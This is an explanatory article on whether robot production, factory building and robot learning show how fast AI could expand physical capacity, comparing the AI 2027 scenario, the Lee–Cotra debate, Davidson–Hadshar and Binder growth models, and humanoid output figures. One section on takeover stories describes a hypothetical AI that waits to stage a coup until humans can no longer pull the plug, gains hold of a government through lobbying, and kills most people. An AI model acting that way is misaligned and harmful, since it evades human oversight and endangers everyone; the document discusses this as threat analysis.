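# Robot production, robot learning and factory building as evidence on how fast AI could expand physical capacity

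## The dispute over physical speed, and what counts as evidence

Forecasters disagree about how fast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the physical world. They differ on how soon AI systems could build robots, factories and power plants in large numbers if they could do most of the work that people now do by thinking, such as engineering, planning and purchasing. Some forecasters expect an enormous robot industry within a year or two. Others expect it to take decades, because machines break, supplies run short, buildings take time to construct and organisations change slowly.

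This dispute is separate from the one about when such AI will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on the best-known fast scenario, distinguishes two kinds of limits that sceptics expect. Some limit AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, and others limit automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. A person can dismiss one kind and still believe in the other. Evidence about robots and factories bears mainly on the limits to automation.

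### The fast claim

The most specific version comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people at every task), and the story then splits into two endings. In the ending where the United States and China race each other, both countries set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual red tape. Displaced workers build the factories while AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to make more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are "producing a million new robots per month". *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can trade with the human economy, compared with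 about twenty years for the present world economy.

In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, yet the robots come sooner. AI Futures Project starts from US car production of about a million a month. In February 2028 OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying and converting a tenth of the car factories, which AI Futures Project thinks might yield 100,000 robots a month, or one for each car they had made. The scenario then has output heading for a million robots a month by the middle of the year. At one robot per car, that would take the entire US car industry, so either the conversion has to spread far beyond a tenth of the plants or the robots have to be much easier to make than cars.

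The authors acknowledge in a footnote that this would be faster than any past conversion of assembly lines. They argue it is plausible because superintelligences would direct everything, talking to each worker and tracking each supplier's deliveries at the same time. They cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. They say they discount the remark heavily, and they are right to, because filling a building with finished computers is a different job from retooling a car plant to make a new product.

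Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, laid out the reasoning in a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Kokotajlo argued that a data centre full of superintelligences, connected to a present-day humanoid such as Tesla's Optimus, should quickly learn to weld and screw parts together with its arms. Kokotajlo saw making enough robots as the harder problem and the more likely bottleneck. Cars and robots probably use similar components and materials, so a very rich AI company would buy car factories or form partnerships with their owners. It would build mining robots, construction robots, vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoids. At first it would also pay millions of people, many of them unskilled, to do the physical work under AI coaching. The phrase "a robot economy in months" comes from the podcast's summary, and Kokotajlo's own account was more guarded.

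In July 2026 AI Futures Project released a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A footnote, quoted by one reader under the announcement, mentions "severe limits on AI progress and robot production", so the scenario's figures cannot serve as a new forecast of what happens without those limits. In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of the plan, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and governments cap growth at one doubling a year, but the summary gives no count of robots. The 2030 date does not show that the group has settled on a later arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the team wanted its scenarios to cover different years, and that 2030 was later than Kokotajlo personally expected.

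AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), however, estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the pace in the group's first scenario, *AI 2027*. Stretching the scenario's whole calendar to match would move the million-a-month mark for robots from the end of 2028 to about the start of 2031. The later date is only arithmetic, since the group estimated the rate for AI developments in general. Still, it means that a shortage of robots in 2028 would refute the scenario's dates but not its claim about how fast robots multiply once superintelligence exists.

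### The slow claim

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case that AI will change the economy slowly. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and treat inventing a method, building useful products and adopting them as separate steps. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, firms and institutions change, so large economic effects take decades. Their main precedent is electric power. Factory owners gained little from it for nearly forty years, until they redesigned whole plants around it.

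The precedent applies well to existing firms. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, whose special economic zones are meant to avoid this kind of delay. Factories there have AI managers from the start, capital is abundant and old routines have little influence. The argument would apply to these zones only if there were delays that persisted even under perfect management.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee looks for such delays in the machines themselves. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR debate when AI could keep running and expanding with no human labour, from the mines to the chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Lee's intuition comes from reporting on robots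 that already worked. Six years after Lee saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee also doubts that humanoids will soon match a human body's reliability and cost of repair, and expects ten to twenty years between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or a billion robots in use.

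That last figure is closer to the fast view than it sounds. At a steady million robots a month, reaching 100 million would take a little over eight years. If output doubled every year from that level, it would take less than three. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when a good enough robot appears and whether production keeps accelerating afterwards.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds present robots back. Cotra leans towards blaming their "brains", which better AI would fix, while Lee stresses hands, balance and durability. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports Cotra's view with the example of amputees who farm and weld using split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do a lot under skilled control. The example doesn't address Lee's worry about durability, since a hook has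 no motors to wear out.

The two camps are partly forecasting different things. In *AI 2027*, factories full of human workers produce the million robots a month. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully autonomous factories. A rapid rise in robot output would therefore be evidence against Lee's view of manufacturing, but would not by itself show that AI could do without people.

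Denain and Rivière (2026) give estimates between these two views in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. If demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. That is far faster than the decades the sceptics expect, but short of the 12 million robots a year that *AI 2027* reaches two years earlier, though that scenario counts many kinds of robot. Neither side can simply adopt these numbers. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly set aside robots building robots, which removes the two things the fast view relies on. They also assume that the robots can do most manual work, which is much of what Lee doubts.

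### Why it matters for takeover stories

Some people fear that AI systems with goals of their own could seize power from humanity or destroy it. An AI that needs human electricians, miners and machine repairers cannot kill everyone without shutting itself down. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI could perhaps stage an open coup in December 2027, but refrains because people could still "pull the plug". It kills most of humanity only in mid-2030, after the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean.

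Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track that number as it falls. Once it reached thousands or hundreds, an AI might manage with a few people it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts that the number can fall so low while robots do only 99% of each job, because the remaining 1% is scattered across the world. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site.

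Slow progress in robotics would not remove every danger, though. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains its hold over the US government through advice and lobbying, before the robot build-up starts. An AI's need for human labour would protect people from being eliminated, but it would do much less to stop the AI from governing them. Lee offers only the hope that people would refuse its orders.

### Signposts and likelihood ratios

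A signpost is an observable quantity whose value should depend on which of two forecasts is right. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one forecast than under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose an observer gives the fast view a 25% chance and the slow view 75%, or odds of 1 to 3. The signpost is whether at least one converted car plant will be making 10,000 robots a month by a certain date. The observer thinks this is 60% likely if the fast view is right and 15% likely if the slow view is right, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a plant succeeds, the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability of the fast view rises to 57%. If none does, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 85 and the probability falls to about 14%. A headline about record humanoid sales would be much weaker evidence. If the observer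 expected it with 90% probability on the fast view and 85% on the slow view, it would raise the probability of the fast view only from 25% to 26%, because both views made it almost equally likely.

Signposts often share a cause, so an observer who multiplies the likelihood ratios for robot sales and motor orders as if they were independent will count the same evidence twice. The fast claim also applies only after AI can run factories, design machines and manage suppliers better than people can, so slow growth in robot output before then is almost as likely on the fast view as on the slow one. Observers can learn more early on from constraints that better thinking might not ease, such as delivery times for parts, the time needed to fit out a plant, or wear on robot joints.

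Cotra and Lee both named observations from the next two or three years that would change their minds. Both would watch the number of humanoids and how well they work, and Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair. They disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count as evidence any robot that takes over more of the work of making chips and power. Lee expects such machines to spread anyway, each with a person beside it, and treats humanoids as the "canary in the coal mine". If robotics progressed rapidly but there were still few humanoids, Lee would see a sign that people remain essential, while Cotra could see support for a shorter forecast.

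### Doubling times and kinds of robot

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times, the time in which a quantity doubles at its current rate. If *m* is the annual multiplier, one year's output divided by the previous year's, then the doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a manufacturer makes 400 robots in one year, 1,000 in the next and 2,500 in the year after. The multiplier is 2.5 each time, and the doubling time is 8.32 / 0.916, or about 9 months. If the company makes 5,000 in the fourth year, it has added more robots than ever before, but the multiplier has dropped to 2 and the doubling time has lengthened to 12 months. The same formula turns the 85% annual growth in *Plan A* into a doubling time of about 13.5 months, close to the one-year figure in *AI 2027*, although one describes a whole economy and the other a set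 of industrial zones.

Which robots a series counts also matters. An industrial robot is a programmable manipulator, usually an arm, that works in factory automation and is counted in the statistics of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. A humanoid robot has a human-like body plan, though some counts include models with two arms on a wheeled base. Quadrupeds walk on four legs and mostly do inspection, security and surveillance. Drones are flying robots, and wheeled robots are mostly household vacuum cleaners.

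| Kind of robot | World output in 2025, as Denain and Rivière estimate it |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 |
| Drones | about 16 million |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million |

Twelve million robots a year would be 750 times the number of humanoids produced in 2025 and 21 times the number of robotic arms, but only about a third of the number of wheeled robots. The total in *AI 2027* combines humanoids with autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and AI Futures Project adds that many of the new machines would be stationary and better described as machine tools. None of the five series measures that combination.

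## Robot doubling time and the argument for fast growth

A country today cannot double its industrial output just by building twice as many factories, because it would have no one to staff the new ones. The argument for fast growth is that AI would remove this limit. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the most detailed case for it in an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers and a series of technical posts. It has four premises:

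1. AI that can do any job a person could do remotely can also control machines as well as people do.
2. Machines under that control can do all the work of making more machines, including robots, factories and power plants.
3. Their owners reinvest much of the output instead of consuming it.
4. Growth then depends on how quickly the economy's capital (its factories, equipment and infrastructure) can make a copy of itself.

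Binder supports the premise about control with the example of remote manipulators. Operators have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so a machine under competent control can evidently do skilled work. But people used these machines only where they could not be present themselves, which may mean the machines were slower or more expensive than working by hand. Binder answers that general-purpose machinery becomes worth building once an AI can replace the operator.

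### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In a May 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used the term *industrial explosion* for accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. They estimate that the first stage, in which AI directs human workers, could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work. Multiplying these gains assumes that they don't overlap, but well-run firms may be productive partly because they have good workers. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* estimates a much smaller gain from better management. It uses US data on how much productivity varies between factories in the same industry, and assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap between average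 and top plants, which would raise a typical industry's productivity by about 12%.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories would make parts for the machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network of factories, rather than any single robot, could reproduce without people. In the final stage, nanotechnology, very small machines reproduce even faster, much as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

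The dispute about the next few years is over the transition from human workers to autonomous factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects this transition to be fairly gradual, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. AI could speed it up by designing the robots and managing the people who build them.

### Two rough estimates

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took about six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, but physical technology stayed as it is today.

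The capital ratio divides the value of manufacturers' physical capital by their annual value added, which is the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought. US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of value added, so at that rate they would need about two years to produce as much as their capital was worth. Davidson and Hadshar print both figures as billions, and their summary inverts the formula, but neither error changes the two-year result. The figures must be trillions, because all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*.

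That answer leaves out compounding. If new capital began producing immediately, the capital stock would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock also wore out each year, it would double in 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar make three corrections to the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time slightly. The ratio also leaves out labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Finally, they expect superhuman AI management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. The reduction from two years to one therefore comes from their guess about AI management. With Binder's 12% gain instead, the estimate would stay close to two years.

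Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock would do three times as much work, and if AI directed it as well as the best workers, that output would double. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

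Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this five-month estimate, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose a manufacturer spreads the cost of a factory over ten years. If robots and factories must both double in one year, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. If the doubling takes two years, it rises only fivefold, and each robot has 24 months to earn back its cost instead of five. Building factories faster also costs more, and a five-month doubling would require new ones within weeks. These two costs bring the estimate to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's cost is human cognitive labour that AI would make almost free, and again reach about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the capital ratio.

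This rough research note gives inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time. The main text puts it on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". The note also cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which each doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

### Why growth might accelerate

With fixed technology, the doubling time would stay constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink because of experience curves, which relate a product's cost to its cumulative production. If robots cost half as much to make, their growth rate would double. Costs have halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production in hardware industries and after 2 to 10 in energy industries. The estimate for the whole economy is 3 doublings. The only figure for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw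 data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

The speed of growth depends heavily on how many times the robot stock must double before its growth rate doubles. Suppose robots at first double once a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the next three take nine months, and the whole infinite series takes six years. If the growth rate instead doubles after every five doublings, the series takes ten years. Physical limits would stop the acceleration long before the series was complete. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also say that any kind of capital whose cost falls slowly could hold back growth in the rest. A steep fall in the price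 of robots would therefore be weak evidence about growth if the price of power plants or machine tools hardly changed.

### The input-output model

Binder's calculation replaces the single ratio of capital to output with data on the whole supply chain, taken from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

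The theory of growth comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy where goods are produced "in the first place from each other". For example, steel goes into the machines that make steel. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) points out that the model does not separate producers from consumers. This description fits an economy of machines better than a human one, because its workers are among the goods it makes.

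In balanced growth, every industry grows at the same rate. In simplified form, the condition is

x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *A* lists the materials, parts and energy that each industry uses up per dollar of output, so *Ax* is what production consumes. *B* lists the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so *Bx* is the total capital. A fraction *d* of that capital wears out each year, and the capital stock grows at the rate *g*. Output has to cover the goods used up in production, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital. The equation leaves out consumption by people, so its solution gives the fastest growth that the production methods allow. The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*.

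A hypothetical economy with two industries illustrates this. One industry makes machines and the other makes power. Machines are used both as parts and as the only kind of capital.

| Needed per $1 of yearly output | Machine industry | Power industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up as parts | $0.30 | none |
| Power used up | $0.10 | none |
| Machines held as capital | $0.60 | $4.00 |

An industry that needs a lot of capital can slow down all the others. Suppose the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year, uses up $30 of them as parts, and needs $10 of power. It holds $60 of capital and the power industry holds $40. If a tenth of this $100 of capital wears out each year, $10 of machines go to replacements, which leaves $60 to add to the capital. The growth rate *g* is therefore 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in about 14 months. If power plants cost twice as much, total capital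 rises to $140, *g* falls to 0.4, and the doubling time lengthens to 21 months, even though the power industry sells only a tenth as much as the machine industry.

Binder does the same with US data from 2017. The model uses 398 of the 402 industries in the tables and adds one for robots and one for computing. It assumes that a $30,000 robot body working almost continuously replaces about four full-time workers, and that a $425,000 unit of data-centre capacity replaces about 130. The model then finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest, which contains far more machinery, metal and construction than the present US economy.

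| Assumptions in Binder's model | Growth rate *g* per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with plants at the output they could reach in an emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency output, with construction delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
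| Delays and costlier mining, with plants running 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 9 months |

Binder writes in AI Frontiers that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Oil would run short after the economy grew severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

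Binder's result is close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the capital ratio, and both methods divide the output of US industry by its capital. Binder's work adds evidence that the result still holds when mines, power plants and construction have to grow along with the factories, but it does not test whether machines could run them.

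### The first doubling takes longer

Growing at the maximum rate requires a particular mix of industries, which the United States doesn't have. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services but too few of the machine tools and too little of the metal that new factories need. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder models the transition to that mix, using a coarser division into 71 sectors and never letting people's consumption fall below its present level.

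Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a low base. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. With plants running as they do now, utility output doubles in 4.3 years. With plants running at emergency output, it doubles in 2.4 years, but construction delays raise that to about four. If half of the economy's income is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, utility output first doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, so these are also rough estimates of the whole economy's first doubling time.

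A simpler version of the model explains the slow start. Suppose investors put a fraction *s* of national income into an autonomous sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. If the sector needs *k* dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, it matches the size of the old economy after

(1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

years. Because *s* is inside a logarithm, the size of the initial investment matters much less than the growth rate. Binder finds that investing 13% of national income, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, gives a first doubling in about five years. Investing only 0.1% still gives one in about twelve.

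The model starts more slowly than *AI 2027*. It passes 20 million robots about four years after full automation. A stock of that size, doubling every year, is then growing at a rate of about 14 million robots a year, close to the 12 million a year that *AI 2027* reaches within a year of setting up its special economic zones. Reaching that rate so soon requires things that Binder leaves out, such as better technology and AI-directed human workers. Binder finds that scrapping or converting existing capital would bring forward the doubling of utilities by a few months at most. That does not rule out a rapid conversion of car plants, because a country could make many more robots long before it doubled its power supply.

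### Frozen methods and hidden bottlenecks

The model assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods. Binder calls this conservative, because companies designed those methods around human workers and their wages. In *Part 3*, Binder lets the methods change. Removing offices, payroll services, driver's cabs and other things that exist only for people brings the doubling time to about nine months. Adding better management, cheaper and less durable equipment, and more labour-intensive production brings it to around six. Binder's central range is four to eight months.

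Some inputs to that range are weak. The limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be made are engineering guesses by Anthropic's AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The evidence that older methods could be useful again is better. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate the US economy could reach if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with expensive machines. A steel mill with many workers and little equipment, which is a poor choice when wages are high, becomes a good one when robots are cheap and capital is scarce.

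Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose existing capital could produce new capital worth twice its own value each year, but each new piece took six months to come into use. The capital stock would double in about seven months. If capital became twice as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about five months, because the six-month delay would remain. At these speeds, construction times would be better evidence than robot prices of how fast capacity could grow.

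The data could also hide a bottleneck, which is a serious gap in a model meant mainly to find out which industries hold back the rest. The tables list purchases for 398 industries, but the figures for total capital cover only about 70 groups, so the model gives each industry its group's average. The model also ignores trade, so it treats imported parts as if US industry could make more of them by its usual methods. A reader of *Part 1* asked about advanced chips, whose factories take years to build and depend on a few very complex machines. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that the economy could make up for long delays by building more capacity, but conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

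Computing could be more expensive as well. Binder's central figure comes from an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The article in AI Frontiers says a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. In *Part 1*, however, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years when plants run as they do now.

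### Payback is not doubling time

Short payback times make the case for fast growth look stronger than it is. In Binder's model, a $30,000 robot that works every hour of the year in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would earn about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double.

A robot's owner can buy a second robot after six weeks only if someone else already has the factory, steel and power to make it. Doubling the whole system requires doubling these too. Most of the capital is in buildings, machinery and power plants, which take much longer than a robot to produce output equal to their own value.

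The six-week figure also depends on human wages, because it is the payback time for the first robots, which compete with people. Binder estimates in *Part 3* that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage. If competition among robot owners drove the price of labour down to that level, the same robot would earn about $21,000 a year and take 17 months to pay for itself. A short payback time is a reason to expect a rush of investment, which is relevant to the premise about reinvestment, but it is weak evidence of how fast capital can copy itself.

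### Tasks that stay human

Binder's calculation assumes that machines can do all the work in mining, construction, manufacturing and power, the industries that produce capital goods. It does not require automating services such as medicine or childcare. The obvious objection is that people would still have to do some of the work in the capital goods industries.

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder adds that by then AI would probably have automated the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is right if workers can learn the remaining jobs and move to where they are, but the result depends heavily on the share of tasks people still do. One task in 20 allows a little over four doublings of output. One in five allows just over two, and one in two allows only one,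 so automating half of the work would produce a boom and then a labour shortage.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy in which machines take over cognitive work much earlier than physical work. Output depends on both computing and human physical labour. With a weight of one half on each, 20% annual growth in computing and a fixed labour force, output grows by only about 10% a year and doubles in seven years. In the paper's example, machines do not take over all physical work until the hundredth year. This delay results from the assumed cost of automating physical work, so the example illustrates the effect of such a bottleneck but is not evidence that one will occur.

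The tasks that stay human may also be the ones that improve most slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that in key US sectors the productivity of capital rose at least five percentage points a year faster than that of labour and general efficiency combined. They argue that automating a task helps mainly because it moves the task from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They call the tasks that hold growth back "weak links".

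*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives some theoretical support to Binder's expectation that growth would automate the remaining tasks. In its model, economic activity produces data, and data let machines take over more tasks. Output can then grow explosively even if production requires both machines and people at any given level of automation. But the model assumes the link between data and automation, and Binder's argument requires that link to hold for repair and construction as well as for computer work.

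### Reinvestment and regulation

The fastest growth rates require owners to reinvest almost everything. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that people invest so little because extra factories would have no workers, and that they would invest far more once robots could staff them. Kurz and Salvadori (2000) make the general point in *The Dynamic Leontief Model and the Theory of Endogenous Growth* that long-run growth in models of this kind depends on how much people save and invest, or on what a planner wants to maximise.

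Binder's main argument for high reinvestment is competition. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's production after two years. This is persuasive for rival states or companies competing for a market, but less so for voters who would rather have shorter working hours and better houses. Even so, moderate saving would be enough for rapid growth. In the transition model, investing more than about 70% of income does not speed anything up, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

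Binder makes a similar argument about regulation. If one US state banned autonomous factories, investors would build them in another, and even if the United States and China both held back, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder says slow adoption would delay growth by only a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks explosive growth will never happen. It does not help forecast whether robots will multiply within a year or two of the AI that could run them, because the two sides disagree about that delay of a few years. Early growth would also depend on chips and machine tools from a few suppliers, so the governments that control those suppliers could slow growth everywhere.

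Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder on a discussion forum, wrote that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair assessment of the whole chain of premises. Still, the model weakens the common objection that ordinary US production methods would by themselves keep growth to a few per cent a year, even if machines could do all the work.

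### What can be observed before full automation

The premise about control is the easiest to test early. Researchers can measure how reliably robots do unfamiliar work and whether better AI improves the same hardware's performance. If much better AI left existing robots nearly as clumsy as before, that would count against the argument for fast growth well before anyone built an autonomous factory.

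We can only partly observe whether machines can make machines. Robot makers can report how many hours of human work go into each robot and how many of the parts they make themselves. The share of the work that still needs people matters more than the trend in sales, because it determines how many times robot production can double before labour runs short. But even a fully automated assembly line would not show whether mines, chip factories and repair work could also run without people.

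Reinvestment is hard to predict because investors today expect to need human workers, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do without that limit. Heavy investment in robot companies would show that investors expect high returns, but that is likely on both views.

While people still staff the factories, nobody can directly observe how fast capital could copy itself, but we can already measure the factors that determine that speed: how long factories and power plants take to build, how much equipment each dollar of output requires, how quickly that equipment wears out, and how far its cost falls each time production doubles. Construction times are especially useful because Binder bases the estimates on the assumption that factories could be ready in three to six months, when they now usually take one or two years.

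## Counting robots: capacity, output, shipments and stock

A report on how many robots a company "produces" can refer to any of five quantities. An announced target is the number the company says it will make by some date. Capacity is the number a production line could make in a year at full speed, and output is the number it actually makes. Shipments are the robots sent to customers. The operational stock is the estimated number in use at one time. These figures can differ a thousandfold for the same company in the same year, because companies announce targets before they have factories and build robots they never sell.

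Unitree, a Chinese company and one of the two largest makers of humanoids, has published several of these figures. It built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500 to customers, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), and its orders were higher still. About 15% of the year's output therefore had not reached a customer.

凤凰网科技's *宇树科技人形机器人累计下线约18000台，2026上半年全球市占率31%* (2026) gives Unitree's total output of two-legged humanoids as about 18,000 by August 2026, up 7,000 since May. But the May figure of 11,000 covers only one model, the G1, so the 7,000 includes every other two-legged robot Unitree had ever made. If all 7,000 had been made since May, Unitree would have produced more than 2,000 a month, although it shipped fewer than 1,000 a month in the first half of the year.

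Makers can also build up inventory. In the first half of 2026, inventories rose 82% at Unitree, to 671 million yuan, and 71% at its Chinese rival UBTech, to 985 million yuan, according to 甲子光年's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026). These could be unsold robots, parts for a busy second half, or the other products that both companies sell. UBTech's customers owed it 1.68 billion yuan at the end of June, more than its revenue for the half-year, so a robot can be shipped before it is paid for.

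Output is the most important measure for judging how fast AI could expand physical capacity, but most published figures are for shipments. The investment bank Morgan Stanley's forecast for China, for example, covers only outside sales and excludes prototypes, trial units and robots for internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Shipments are a fair substitute for output as long as makers sell nearly everything they build. They would be a poor substitute in an industrial explosion, because a company whose robots can build factories has good reason to keep them.

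### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has a large production line for humanoid robots but has delivered almost none. In October 2026 Elon Musk told investors that the company had installed most of a line in Fremont, California, that could make a million Optimus humanoids a year, or about 20,000 a week. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that "early production" had started there. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he expected the line to take at least a year to reach full speed because parts of the design were still changing. Press reports in August had put the actual rate at several hundred a week, a few per cent of capacity. Tesla's October update to shareholders gave no output figure.

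Tesla has fallen far short of its earlier targets for Optimus. In July 2024 Musk hoped to be making the robot in high volume for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he said that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 that year but would probably manage several thousand. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the world total, and Counterpoint put Tesla's share at nearly 5%, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That would be just under 800 robots, or about 8% of the planned 10,000. The two estimates may differ because Tesla kept most of its robots, and a robot can count as installed without being sold.

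Musk now expects to deliver Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027, once Tesla has improved its hands, durability and AI. In December he also gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the likely date for large-scale production, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks and collect training data. If it builds them before it starts selling to others, it will be one of the world's largest makers of humanoids with almost no shipments. Shipment figures would leave out all of these robots, and treating the line's capacity as output would overstate production at least fiftyfold.

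All of this is weak evidence of how fast a factory can make humanoids, because Tesla installed its line before it had finished the robot, and the unfinished design is limiting output. If Tesla settles on a design, the time it then takes to go from a few hundred robots a week to 20,000 will be direct evidence of how quickly a company can expand production of a complicated robot.

### Other makers' targets

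Other companies show similar gaps between what they plan and what they make or sell.

| Maker | Target or capacity | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics (US) | 10,000 a year at its RoboFab plant | about 150 to 500 a year |
| UBTech (China) | 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026; a new plant with capacity for 10,000 a year | 921 full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 |
| AgiBot (China) | 40,000 to 50,000 shipments in 2026 | 8,400 to 9,700 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 |

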